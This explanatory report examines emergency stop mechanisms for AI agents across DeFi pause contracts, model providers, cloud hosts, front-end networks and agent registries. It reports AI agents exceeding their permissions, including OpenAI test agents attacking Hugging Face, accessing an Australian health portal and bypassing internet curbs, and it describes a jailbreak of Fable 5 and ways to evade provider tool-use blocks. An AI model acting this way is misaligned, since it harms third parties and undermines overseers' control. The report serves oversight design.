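Time limits are another defence, and they can apply to each pause or to the power to pause. In Balancer's version 5 pools, the power to pause expired on a fixed date, whether or not the code was safe. A better design limits each pause but keeps the power for as long as the code might have flaws. Lido, a service that manages deposits of ether, used both limits in its GateSeal. A committee could pause named contracts for a fixed period, and its power to do so had an end date. Lido acknowledges that a pause might end before its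 DAO decides on a remedy. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) reports that in Lido's newer CircuitBreaker, the DAO appoints a pauser for each contract, who can pause it for a limited time.

Guardians can sometimes get around a limit on the length of each pause by pausing again. Balancer's version 6 pools restart automatically if nobody renews the pause, but until the power to pause expires in 2028, an authorised person can lift a pause and impose another in the same transaction. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* proposes closing this loophole by forbidding a second pause for some time after the first. That would protect users from a guardian who wants to keep a contract paused indefinitely, but an attacker could wait for the first pause to end and then exploit any flaw the developers had not yet fixed, while nobody could pause the contract again.

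Defenders also point to votes held after the emergency. The Sui vote gave the return of the money more authority than a decision by a few companies would have. But Sui's validators had frozen the tokens days earlier, and a vote against returning them would not have undone that week's freeze. A vote can have more effect on the next emergency. After StakeWise's committee recovered its stolen tokens by destroying them in the thief's wallet and issuing new ones, the team started a vote to give up that power. Giving it up would prevent abuse but leave StakeWise without its best defence against another theft.

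*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* expresses the choice as a sum:

Expected cost = cost of having the power + Σ probability of attack × (time to contain × damage per minute + disruption)

The Σ sums the second part over every kind of attack. Suppose one kind has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year and costs $1 million a minute. A guardian who takes 30 minutes to respond leaves an expected loss of $600,000 a year, and a committee that takes 75 minutes leaves $1.5 million. If both cause the same disruption, the single guardian is worth having only if the extra risk of abuse costs less than $900,000 a year. Nobody can measure that risk precisely, a limitation noted in the study, and real attacks often stop because there is no money left to take. At Cetus, either response would have come too late to prevent the theft.

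The evidence so far favors the defenders of emergency pauses for services that hold a lot of money and whose code may still have flaws. Balancer lost far more in pools that nobody could pause than in those it could. The critics are right that a power to stop trading should not grow into a power to take property, and several of the recoveries above depended on a power to take property.

### Pauses for agents' payments

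An x402 payment passes directly from one address to another, so there is no pool between agents A and B to pause. Owners could instead keep their agents' money in smart-contract wallets that check a shared pause flag before paying, which would be more selective than pausing USDC. A guardian could then stop thousands of agents with one transaction, but only those whose owners had chosen such a wallet.

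DeFi's practice of letting users withdraw funds during a pause would suit agents well. A halt could block new purchases but allow refunds. It could also let owners cancel payments that their agents had signed but that had not yet settled, which Circle's pause does not allow.

A limit on outflows would also carry over to agents and may be the most useful feature for them. Like Mastercard's spending limits, it would cap the loss before anyone recognised a fault, and a wallet contract could enforce it without a payment company. But owners would have to set the limit high enough for busy days, and it would not stop an agent from passing on a faulty instruction for free.

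Speed would matter even more than in DeFi if a fault spread from agent to agent. If the number of affected agents doubled every ten minutes, it would grow to eight times its starting size in the 30 minutes a key holder typically takes, and to between 64 and 512 times in the 60 to 90 minutes a committee takes. A program like Hypernative's would be the natural guardian, but the problem at Balancer was easier to detect because tokens were visibly leaving the pools. A wave of needless purchases might be hard to distinguish from strong sales. An automatic guardian for agents would therefore raise more false alarms, so its pauses would have to be short and easy to lift.

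Short pauses would also do less harm. The cost formula treats disruption as a single shock, on the grounds that a three-hour pause does not do three times the harm of a one-hour pause. That may be fair for an exchange whose customers can trade later. But an agent that sells data by the request loses income for every minute it is closed, and its buyers may need the data before the pause ends.

Emergency pauses are harder to use when the same faulty code runs under separate control. Copies of Balancer's code had the same flaw, but Balancer's guardian could not pause them, so stopping Balancer did not protect their customers. Thousands of agents could likewise run the same faulty software under different owners, and each owner's guardian could pause only that owner's agents.

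## Could the companies that serve AI models pause the agents that run on them?

Agents with different owners and no common guardian may still depend on the same model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Agent A, which writes market reports, needs an answer from its provider before it can choose a data seller or decide to pay one.

An agent's program sends the model a request with the task, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools, which are the actions the program can carry out. The model replies with the next action, such as buying freight prices from agent B. The program carries it out, adds the result to the record and sends another request. A job of fifty steps takes about fifty requests, and the provider can refuse any of them. It can therefore stop an agent without sending out a stop order, just as a card issuer can stop spending by declining the next charge.

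### What a provider can switch off

| Control | What it stops | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Access key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software | Requests that use the key | Any other agents that share the key |
| Account | All of one customer's requests | The customer's other products |
| Rate limit | Requests above a set number per minute | Busy customers, who slow down |
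| Tool use | Requests for actions, but not ordinary conversation | Agents that are working properly |
| Model | All requests to one model | Everyone who uses that model |
| Region | Requests from one country | Everyone in that country |

A rate limit could slow the spread of a fault without stopping honest agents. Suppose a faulty instruction spreads among agents that each make six requests a minute, and the number of affected agents doubles every ten minutes. If the provider allowed each agent only one request a minute, and the fault spread in proportion to requests, the number would double once an hour. After an hour, it would be twice the starting number instead of 64 times. Honest agents would also work more slowly.

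A provider could also refuse only requests that list a payment tool, which would stop agents from buying things but let them keep reading and writing. Developers could get around this fairly easily by leaving the tool off the list, asking the model to describe its next step in prose, and having their own program turn that description into a payment.

None of these controls can stop an action that an agent has already started. If the provider refused A's next request just after A had signed a payment, the payment could still settle, and B could deliver data that no model would read. Agents also write small programs and schedule them to run later, and these programs don't need a model to run. If A had passed part of its job to an agent that used another provider, that agent would keep working too.

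### Which requests belong together

Providers see more of what an agent is doing than a bank or a facilitator does, because the agent's requests usually include its task and the results so far. But they see this activity grouped by access key, and a key doesn't always correspond to a single agent. A company might run a thousand agents on one key, so blocking the key to stop one faulty agent would also stop the other 999.

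The opposite problem arises when one job uses several keys. A's owner might use an expensive model from one provider to plan the report and a cheap model from another to read web pages. Neither provider would see the whole job. If the first provider blocked its key, the planning would stop, but the page-reading program could keep working through its list.

Resellers make the grouping even coarser. Many businesses reach a model through a cloud company or a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several providers. The provider may then see only the reseller's key, just as a bank may see only the ID of a Visa agent enabler. The provider would need the reseller's help to find the right customer.

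### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to switch off a model for all its users at short notice. It had released the new model in two versions on 9 June. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

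On 12 June, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The order threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

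In the timeline below, the time the order arrived comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The next three times come from services that collect status notices: IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) and Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
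|---|---|
| 12 June, 21:21 | Anthropic receives the order |
| 13 June, 00:50 | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 13 June, 01:26 | Amazon's cloud service says Anthropic has asked it to revoke both models in all regions |
| 13 June, 08:25 | Netlify, a web-hosting company, reports that Fable 5 requests through its gateway are failing |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some American organisations |
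| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services |

Anthropic may have cut off access before it posted its notice, so these times give only a rough idea of the latency. They do suggest that a provider can stop a model worldwide within a few hours of deciding to. But Anthropic could not do it alone, because Amazon also served the models to its own cloud customers and had to revoke their access. Cloud customers also got Fable 5 back later than Anthropic's direct users did, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

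The suspension left every other Claude model running, but Americans lost Fable 5 along with the foreigners the order was aimed at. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the practical effect "a global kill switch". Anthropic could choose what to suspend only by facts it could check. A provider told to stop "all agents that trade" would have the same problem, unless it already knew which of its customers' programs were trading.

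The suspension probably did not reduce the danger much. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government had not restricted OpenAI's comparable models. In an open letter quoted by the law firm Steptoe, a group of security leaders complained that the controls had "taken the best models away from defenders".

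The suspension ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier as a narrower safeguard. The classifier is a small AI system that checks requests and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that it stops the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. However, the classifier also flags more harmless coding work.

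A classifier like this would make a much better circuit breaker for agents than suspending the model, because it could block one kind of request and let the rest through. But Anthropic took more than two weeks to train the classifier, test it and satisfy the government, even though it already had a report describing exactly what to block. In the first hours of a new fault, a provider would probably have only blunter controls, such as suspending the model.

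### Nine days to recognise its own agents

The Fable 5 case provides little evidence about detection, since an outsider found the problem and the government made the decision. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, is a better guide. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July, while Fortune (2026) reports that it ran from 9 to 13 July. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face stopped them itself, two days after detecting them, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run because its parameters are public.

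OpenAI worked out what had happened only after the attack was over. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it that day without realising that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July OpenAI found that agents had attacked one of its internal systems and began revoking the credentials involved. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised that the two attacks were part of the same incident.

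The nine days from 11 July to 20 July may understate how long detection took. OpenAI later traced the behaviour behind the attack to more than two months before it, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The delay occurred even though OpenAI ran the agents, the models and the machines. A provider whose customers run the agents sees only their requests to the model, and would find it harder to connect those requests with damage at another company.

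Some cases took longer. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health-services portal while looking for figures on drug spending. OpenAI found the incident 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* (in Romanian). A circuit breaker that relied on OpenAI to notice the danger sign could not have acted on it during those seven weeks.

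### A rule for pausing in doubt

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face attack by stopping its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each job separately before letting it resume. A significant number of jobs were still paused on 18 August, about four weeks after OpenAI had identified its agents. OpenAI had to rebuild parts of its research systems before resuming, whereas stock exchanges reopen in fifteen minutes because they have little to repair.

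OpenAI had also paused a model that July for a different reason. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model, which was meant for long tasks, had failed during limited internal use in ways that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI withdrew access and used the failures to design new tests.

OpenAI then introduced a monitoring system with a rule for emergencies. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

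This is probably the closest thing to a stock-market trigger that any provider has described. It leaves people in charge, but if they hesitate, a pause follows. However, the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. A provider that extended it to customers' agents would have to absorb that cost or pass it on, and customers would want an explanation if it paused their honest agents.

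The arrangements failed an early test on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot it should not have been able to reach. The monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, according to Mediafax. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

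Detection took 15 minutes, and deciding to stop the agent and then stopping it took ten times as long. If the 30-minute rule had applied and worked, the agent would have stopped about 45 minutes after reaching the chatbot instead of nearly three hours. Mediafax also reports that the monitoring system had rated some similar cases as less serious than it should have. In some of them, OpenAI had assumed that an agent hadn't reached the outside world because it failed to get the information it wanted, when it had.

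OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its systems further. Inference means running a trained model. The pause seems to have targeted OpenAI's own research, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if a provider withdrew tool use from thousands of paying customers. It does show that a provider can single out tool use when it orders a pause.

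### Eleven weeks' notice for Cursor

Cutting off a customer in a dispute can take weeks. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought, on 12 November. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms of service and described the date as the longest notice its contract allowed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

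Eleven weeks' notice is useless in an emergency. Providers' contracts generally let them suspend a customer sooner for misuse, but a customer whose agents malfunctioned because of a fault that spread from someone else's agents might not have broken any term. To pause such customers quickly, a provider would need to include that right in the contract beforehand.

Under the notice, Cursor's users could still use OpenAI's models by entering their own access key or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. A pause aimed at one well-known customer would not stop anyone who could reach the same model through another account, unless the provider and its resellers also closed those routes.

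Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI accounted for about 5 per cent of the tool's traffic, so most of its users already relied on other models. Anthropic's Tom Brown responded to the news by promising more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

### What happens when a model fails

Providers' models also go down by accident, and these outages show what customers do when a model suddenly becomes unavailable. The examples below come from VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* and Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) and *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026).

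| Date in 2026 | Models affected | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Several Opus and Sonnet models | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| 17 June | Opus 4.8 | 42 minutes |
| 21 July | Fable 5 | 48 minutes |

All three caused higher error rates, which is milder than a halt because some requests may still succeed. The Next Web (2026) reports another outage across several models on 23 June, and IsDown (2026) lists four incidents under 16 June.

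There seems to be no public count of how many businesses stopped during these outages and how many switched to another model, but the suspension of Fable 5 offers two small examples. Requests for Fable 5 through Netlify's gateway failed. Cosmic, which sells software for managing web content, told its customers in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that any agents rerouted automatically to Opus 4.8 would stay there until somebody moved them back.

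Such a switch takes only a few lines of code, which try one model and, if the request fails, try the next on a list. If both models come from the same provider, as in Cosmic's case, the switch helps during an outage of one model but not if the provider refuses all requests. If the list includes a rival's model, the switch works in both cases. Frequent outages give businesses a good reason to add a rival's model, so each outage probably makes a later halt a little easier to escape.

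### Substitution and escape

Model providers are arguably the strongest chokepoint because an agent can't decide to do anything without a model, whereas one that can't pay can still pass on a faulty instruction. A provider's halt also works whether the agent pays with USDC, a card or an invoice, and only a handful of companies sell access to the most capable models.

Agents' ability to switch models weakens this case considerably, though how much depends on where the fault lies. Suppose a bad update to one provider's model makes agents buy the same data repeatedly. An agent that switches to a rival's model avoids the fault and can keep working, which is better than pausing every agent. But if the fault is an instruction that agents pass to one another, an agent that switches carries the instruction with it in its task record, and the new model may or may not ignore it.

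In a hypothetical market where one provider served 40 per cent of trading agents and half of those could switch automatically to a rival, a pause by that provider would stop only 20 per cent of all trading agents. If several providers that together served 90 per cent paused at once, an agent that switched from one to another would still be stopped. To keep trading, it would need a smaller provider outside the group or a model running on its owner's machines, which no provider could cut off.

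Some agents may not switch providers right away. Models differ in how they follow instructions and use tools, so a business that had tested its agents on only one model might prefer to wait out an hour's halt, though few would wait 18 days. A pause by one provider is therefore likely to work best in its first hours, and rivals have a commercial reason to shorten that period as much as possible.

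## Could cloud hosts and network operators cut agents off?

An agent that changes model providers usually keeps the same rented machine and internet connection. The companies that supply these could cut it off whichever model it used, and so could the companies that handle traffic to the websites it buys from.

The table below covers a purchase by agent A from agent B's website. The speeds are rough estimates of how long a halt would take after someone orders it.

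| Operator | What it can see | What it can stop | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host, which rents A its machine | Who pays, how busy the machine is and which addresses it contacts | The machine, or some of its connections | Minutes |
| Front-end network, which receives B's visitors before B does | Each request and reply | Selected requests to B | Minutes |
| Domain-name company, which keeps B's web name working | Who registered the name | New visits to B under that name | Minutes to days |
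| Internet provider | The addresses at both ends, but not encrypted contents | All traffic to or from an address | Minutes |

A only buys, so it needs no website or domain name of its own. Front-end networks and domain-name companies can stop it only by acting on the sellers and other services it uses.

### What a host knows about its customers

A cloud host can shut down a machine quickly, but it usually can't tell which program on the machine is an agent. An agent might share a machine with a firm's website and accounting software, and shutting down the machine would stop all three.

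A machine that contacts a model provider every few seconds, and x402 sellers in between, is probably running an agent that buys things. A host that saw this traffic could block the machine's connections to the sellers and leave everything else running. But the host would need an up-to-date list of sellers' addresses, and A could get around the block by sending its requests through a machine at another host.

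Hosts have traditionally acted on complaints rather than searching for abuse themselves. In 2021 Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud host, relied mainly on customers and the public to report abuse, according to TechCentral. When it suspended a customer, it justified the decision with publicly visible material, not data on its servers. AWS's *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021) adds that employees reviewed the reports manually. In 2020 they handled thousands of reports and acted against content or resources in about 75 accounts. That figure excludes spam, malware and phishing, which probably resemble a runaway agent more closely and which Amazon may handle faster.

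### How Parler left Amazon and came back

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, is the best-known customer that Amazon has cut off. Amazon began receiving complaints about violent posts on Parler in November 2020 and spent weeks asking the company to remove them. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, Amazon sent Parler a suspension notice, which took effect just before midnight Pacific time on 10 January.

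Nearly all of the delay came before the decision. Amazon can act immediately on some illegal material, such as images of child abuse. But someone familiar with earlier cases told Bloomberg, in a report carried by TechCentral, that decisions to cut off customers like Parler always involved the head of AWS. A fault among agents would probably resemble the Parler case more closely, at least at first, because someone would have to judge whether a burst of purchases was a mistake.

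Amazon later told Congress that it had suspended only the services that made Parler's site public, and had left the account open. It also preserved Parler's data so that Parler could move it elsewhere. Parler's chief executive expected the site to be offline for a week while his team rebuilt it "from scratch", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He said many companies were competing for Parler's business.

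Parler returned on 15 February, five weeks after Amazon stopped hosting it, though some users still couldn't reach it that day (Los Angeles Times, *Parler back online after getting boot from Amazon over riot*, 2021). Its new host was SkySilk, a small company in Los Angeles (Turton, *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk*, 2021).

Most agents could move much faster than Parler did. Parler had to rebuild a large public website, and few hosts may have wanted the publicity. A is a small program whose model runs elsewhere. If its owner had a copy of the program and its keys, he could probably start it on another host within an hour. A busy seller with a large database would take longer to move, so a suspension by its host would keep it offline longer.

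A suspended customer could also open a new account with the same host under another name. Identity checks on new customers would make this harder, and the host would know whom to call when an agent misbehaved. The checks would not help much if other hosts skipped them, and they would not help a host recognise an agent.

Parler sued Amazon and called the suspension politically motivated. Apple and Google had removed Parler's app from their stores at about the same time, but Amazon told Congress that it had not discussed the suspension with either company. A host that paused honest customers' agents could expect similar lawsuits, and would have a weaker defence if those customers had not broken its terms.

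### Machines that kept running

Outages give some idea of what would happen if a host stopped its services deliberately. Starting late on 19 October 2025, a fault disrupted Amazon Web Services in the Northern Virginia region for about fourteen and a half hours. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to two copies of a program that maintained internet address records. The copies interfered with each other, and one deleted the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on.

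Machines already running kept working, but for much of the outage customers couldn't start new ones. A's program would have carried on unless it needed one of the failed services. A firm that started a new machine for each agent would have had to wait. A host could block new machines on purpose, to stop the number of agents from growing without interrupting work in progress. That would help if a fault made agents launch copies of themselves on new machines, but it wouldn't stop the agents that were already faulty.

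The outage could also have left owners with no easy way to stop a runaway agent. For about an hour and a half, many customers had trouble signing in to the website where they manage their machines. Any company that relied on its host's controls for an emergency stop would need another way to reach its machines.

Restarting took far longer than fixing the original fault. Engineers restored the missing address after two hours and 37 minutes. The system that starts new machines then had such a large backlog that it made no progress, and Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the system, which took another eleven hours to recover fully. On Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand, Amazon held back background jobs so that requests from people waiting for an answer could go first. A host that had paused thousands of agents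 could use the same method to let them back in gradually.

Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received over 11 million reports of problems at more than 2,500 companies during the outage, according to Salina Post (2025). TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025) reports a later count of more than 17 million by the technology company Ookla. These are counts of complaints, so they are a poor guide to how many automated programs stopped. Market share is a slightly better guide. The research firm Gartner, cited by CBS News, puts Amazon's share of the cloud infrastructure market at 38 per cent. If trading agents were spread among cloud hosts in the same proportions, Amazon could stop 38 per cent of the agents in the cloud and none of those on private hardware.

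### Blocking agents at the seller's website

A front-end network can be much more selective than a host. Cloudflare, the best-known, provides security and other services for about a fifth of all websites, according to Semafor's *Cloudflare outage takes down large parts of the internet* (2025). Requests to these sites go first to Cloudflare, which decrypts them, applies the site owner's rules and passes on the ones the rules allow. A machine-learning model also gives each request a bot score, an estimate of whether a program sent it. Site owners use the scores to decide which bots to let in.

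x402's messages travel over the web, so a network in front of B's site could read them. It could refuse all requests that carry an x402 payment, or only those with large payments or from certain buyers, while still letting people read the site. It would refuse them before B had done any work or A had paid.

The network could also charge agents instead of blocking them, by sending the 402 reply on the site owner's behalf. If the price rose during an emergency, agents with spending limits would buy less, and agents with an urgent need could still get through. But a faulty agent with no spending limit might pay the higher price and continue.

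A bot score is a cruder signal than a payment message. It may show that a visitor is a program, but not whether the program is a shopping agent, a search engine or a tool that checks that the site is working. Visa's agent signatures would help, but only for registered agents.

Normally, site owners set these rules. If each had to switch on a block separately, a halt would spread slowly, and some sellers would refuse because they were making money from the faulty purchases. Cloudflare could instead offer an emergency rule that site owners accepted in advance. A seller that disliked the rule could leave Cloudflare by pointing its domain name directly at its own server.

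### A bad file at Cloudflare

On 18 November 2025 the bot-scoring system caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to a database more than doubled the number of entries in a file the system uses to recognise bots. Cloudflare refreshes this file every few minutes and sends it to its entire network. The new version exceeded a limit in the software that handles web traffic, and the software failed. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company, saw errors begin at about 11:30 UTC and, within minutes, affect a significant percentage of the Cloudflare-dependent services it was watching.

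So a front-end network can change what happens on millions of websites within minutes, which is fast enough for a circuit breaker. But the outage showed a danger in basing a circuit breaker on bot scores. On an older part of the network, the software kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Sites that used the scores to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors, while sites whose rules didn't use the scores were unaffected.

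Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing as good and bad versions of the file alternated. They took about three hours to find the cause and send out a correct file. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, but some services needed restarting and did not recover until 17:06.

Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, a system that introduces such changes in stages, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. This should prevent many accidents, but it could slow down an emergency block on agents. If a block suddenly refused thousands of requests, Snapstone might treat it as a fault and reverse it. Cloudflare would need to test the block beforehand and have a separate, faster way to deploy it.

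The outage also hit the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. If agents' requests to a model pass through the same front-end network, its operator could cut the agents off from the model as well as from sellers.

### Names and connections

The domain name system translates a website's name into the numerical address that computers use to reach it. If the company that manages B's name suspended it, A could no longer look B up. Some computers could still reach B for a while, because they store addresses after looking them up.

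The Amazon outage shows how quickly such a change can spread. Systems that needed DynamoDB could not open new connections once its address disappeared. After Amazon restored the address, customers reconnected over about fifteen minutes as their stored records expired. Some websites let other computers store their addresses for hours or days, so suspending their names would take longer to work.

Suspending a name blocks everyone who tries to visit, including customers who want a refund. B could register another name, or give its regular buyers its numerical address. Suspending a facilitator's name would affect many sellers at once, until they switched to another facilitator.

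Internet providers have even less information. They can see that A's machine is exchanging data with a certain address, but encryption hides the purchase. Many websites behind a front-end network can share one address, so a provider that blocked the address to stop B might also cut off unrelated shops. A data centre often has connections from several providers, and all of them would have to apply the block. Governments sometimes order providers to disconnect whole regions, but that stops far more than agents.

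### The British advice to "pull the plug"

An agent's owner can distinguish it from other software more easily than any of these companies can. On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice for organisations that build or operate agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the advice followed several incidents in which AI systems had acted without permission, and formal guidance will eventually replace it.

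The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt their agents immediately. Turner writes in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that stopping an agent's own program may not be enough. Organisations should also be able to quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its link to the model. Restricting network access would also contain any small programs the agent had left running.

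Other parts of the advice would make a halt easier. The NCSC recommends running agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, and blocking all connections except those on an approved list. A's owner could then stop its purchases by taking sellers off the list, while leaving A connected to the systems that record its activity. The NCSC also recommends credentials that expire quickly. If A's permission to pay lasted ten minutes, its owner could refuse to renew it, and A would soon be unable to pay even if nobody could find the machine it was running on.

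Somebody still has to be available to act. The NCSC suggests that organisations first run experiments during office hours, when more people are watching, and move to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective. Harshil Parikh of the software-security company Checkmarx, quoted by Professional Security, argues that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting".

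All of this advice concerns an organisation's own agents. If every owner followed it, the owners of A and B could each stop their own agent but not the other's, and they would have no shared signal to act on. A fault could keep spreading among the agents of the owners who noticed it last. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), joint guidance from the cyber-security agencies of five countries, is likewise meant to help organisations manage the agents they design, deploy and operate.

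The NCSC does make one recommendation that reaches beyond the owner, which is that outsiders should be able to identify whose agent is contacting them, for example from its internet address or a label in its messages. A seller that received thousands of pointless orders could then find the owner and ask them to stop the agent. With such labels, OpenAI might have taken less than nine days to recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face, if the agents had kept the labels on.

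The British government has begun to consider incidents that an agent's owner fails to contain. In a speech reported in Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would develop ways to respond to incidents involving agents, including by containing them and supporting those affected.

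## Could agent registries and communication protocols carry a stop order?

If outsiders could tell whose agent was contacting them, as the NCSC recommends, they could refuse to deal with agents that an authority had told everyone to avoid. Agents already have several ways to find and recognise one another, and each might carry a stop order.

| Where agents look | Who controls an entry | What that party can do |
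|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | The agent's owner | Take the card down |
| MCP registry | The registry's maintainers | Mark an entry as deleted |
| ERC-8004 registries | Whoever holds the entry's token | Change the entry |
| Public-key directory | The company behind the agent | Remove a key |

### Who can remove an entry

An A2A agent card is a short file that describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. According to *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), the card sits at a standard address on the agent's own website. Only the owner, the website's host or its domain-name company could take it down. There is also no master list of agents. A commenter in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004* points out that A2A's papers mention no central registry and no single way to register.

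The official MCP registry is run by maintainers, though it lists tool servers rather than agents. Anyone can report a server for spam, malicious code or impersonation, and the maintainers can then block it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). But they normally just change the server's status to "deleted" and leave its details readable, according to Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy*. They also don't remove servers for having security vulnerabilities. A server whose flaw was spreading a fault among agents might therefore stay listed until somebody showed that it was malicious.

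Other directories copy the registry, typically about once an hour. The Model Context Protocol documentation recommends, but doesn't require, that they keep each server's status up to date. A directory that copied hourly would record a deletion half an hour late on average. In that time, a fault that doubled every ten minutes would grow eightfold.

*ERC-8004*, an Ethereum standard for agent registries, is designed to give each agent a "censorship-resistant identifier". Each registry entry is a blockchain token controlled by its holder, and the standard contains no function that would let anyone else suspend it. The entry points to a file with the agent's details. If that file is on an ordinary website, the host could take it down, but the entry would remain. An agent can also register on several blockchains. Quicknode, which provides blockchain infrastructure, lists five blockchains that have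 the standard's contracts, including Ethereum and Base.

The software library *erc8004 0.4.0* calls the identity contract "IdentityRegistryUpgradeable". The name suggests that somebody can replace the contract's code, and that person could presumably add a way to suspend entries. Agents' owners might then move to a registry that nobody could change.

### Signed requests

Being listed in a directory doesn't prove that a particular request came from the listed agent. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a way to prove which agent sent a request. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and their draft belongs to a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

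The company behind an agent publishes a public key in a directory on its website. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the directory's address. The receiving site fetches the public key, checks the signature and saves a copy of the key for later visits. It can then limit or block all requests with that company's signature. As with a model provider's access keys, blocking a key that several agents share also blocks the ones that are working properly.

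A company that wants to disown an agent can remove its key from the directory, but sites that have saved a copy of the key will accept it until the copy expires, which takes 24 hours in the draft's example. Suppose many sites have saved the key, and their last checks are spread evenly over the previous day. The share that still accepts the key *t* hours after its removal is then 1 − *t*/24, which is 96 per cent after one hour and half after 12 hours.

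For 90 per cent of sites to refuse the key within 15 minutes, saved copies would have to expire after about 17 minutes. A directory serving a million sites would then receive about 1,000 requests a second instead of 12. A large company could handle that load, but a small one might struggle.

Revoking a credential means withdrawing it so that others who check it stop accepting its holder. Meunier and Major state that their draft defines no way to do this, and that removing a key is not revocation. A company has no channel for telling other sites that a key is bad, and sites have no standard way to warn one another. A site that notices a problem can block the agent immediately, but only for itself.

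The draft is also meant for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. An agent can stop signing, or set up a new directory under another name, and the draft tells sites not to infer anything from a missing signature. A site could still refuse unsigned requests, but it would also turn away people, since most web requests carry no signature.

### Delisting an agent without stopping it

Agent A doesn't need a directory to buy from agent B a second time, because it can save B's address after the first purchase. If every directory delisted B, B would stop getting new customers but keep its existing ones. That might help against a new fraudulent seller with few customers, but not against a fault in a popular seller whose customers all have its address.

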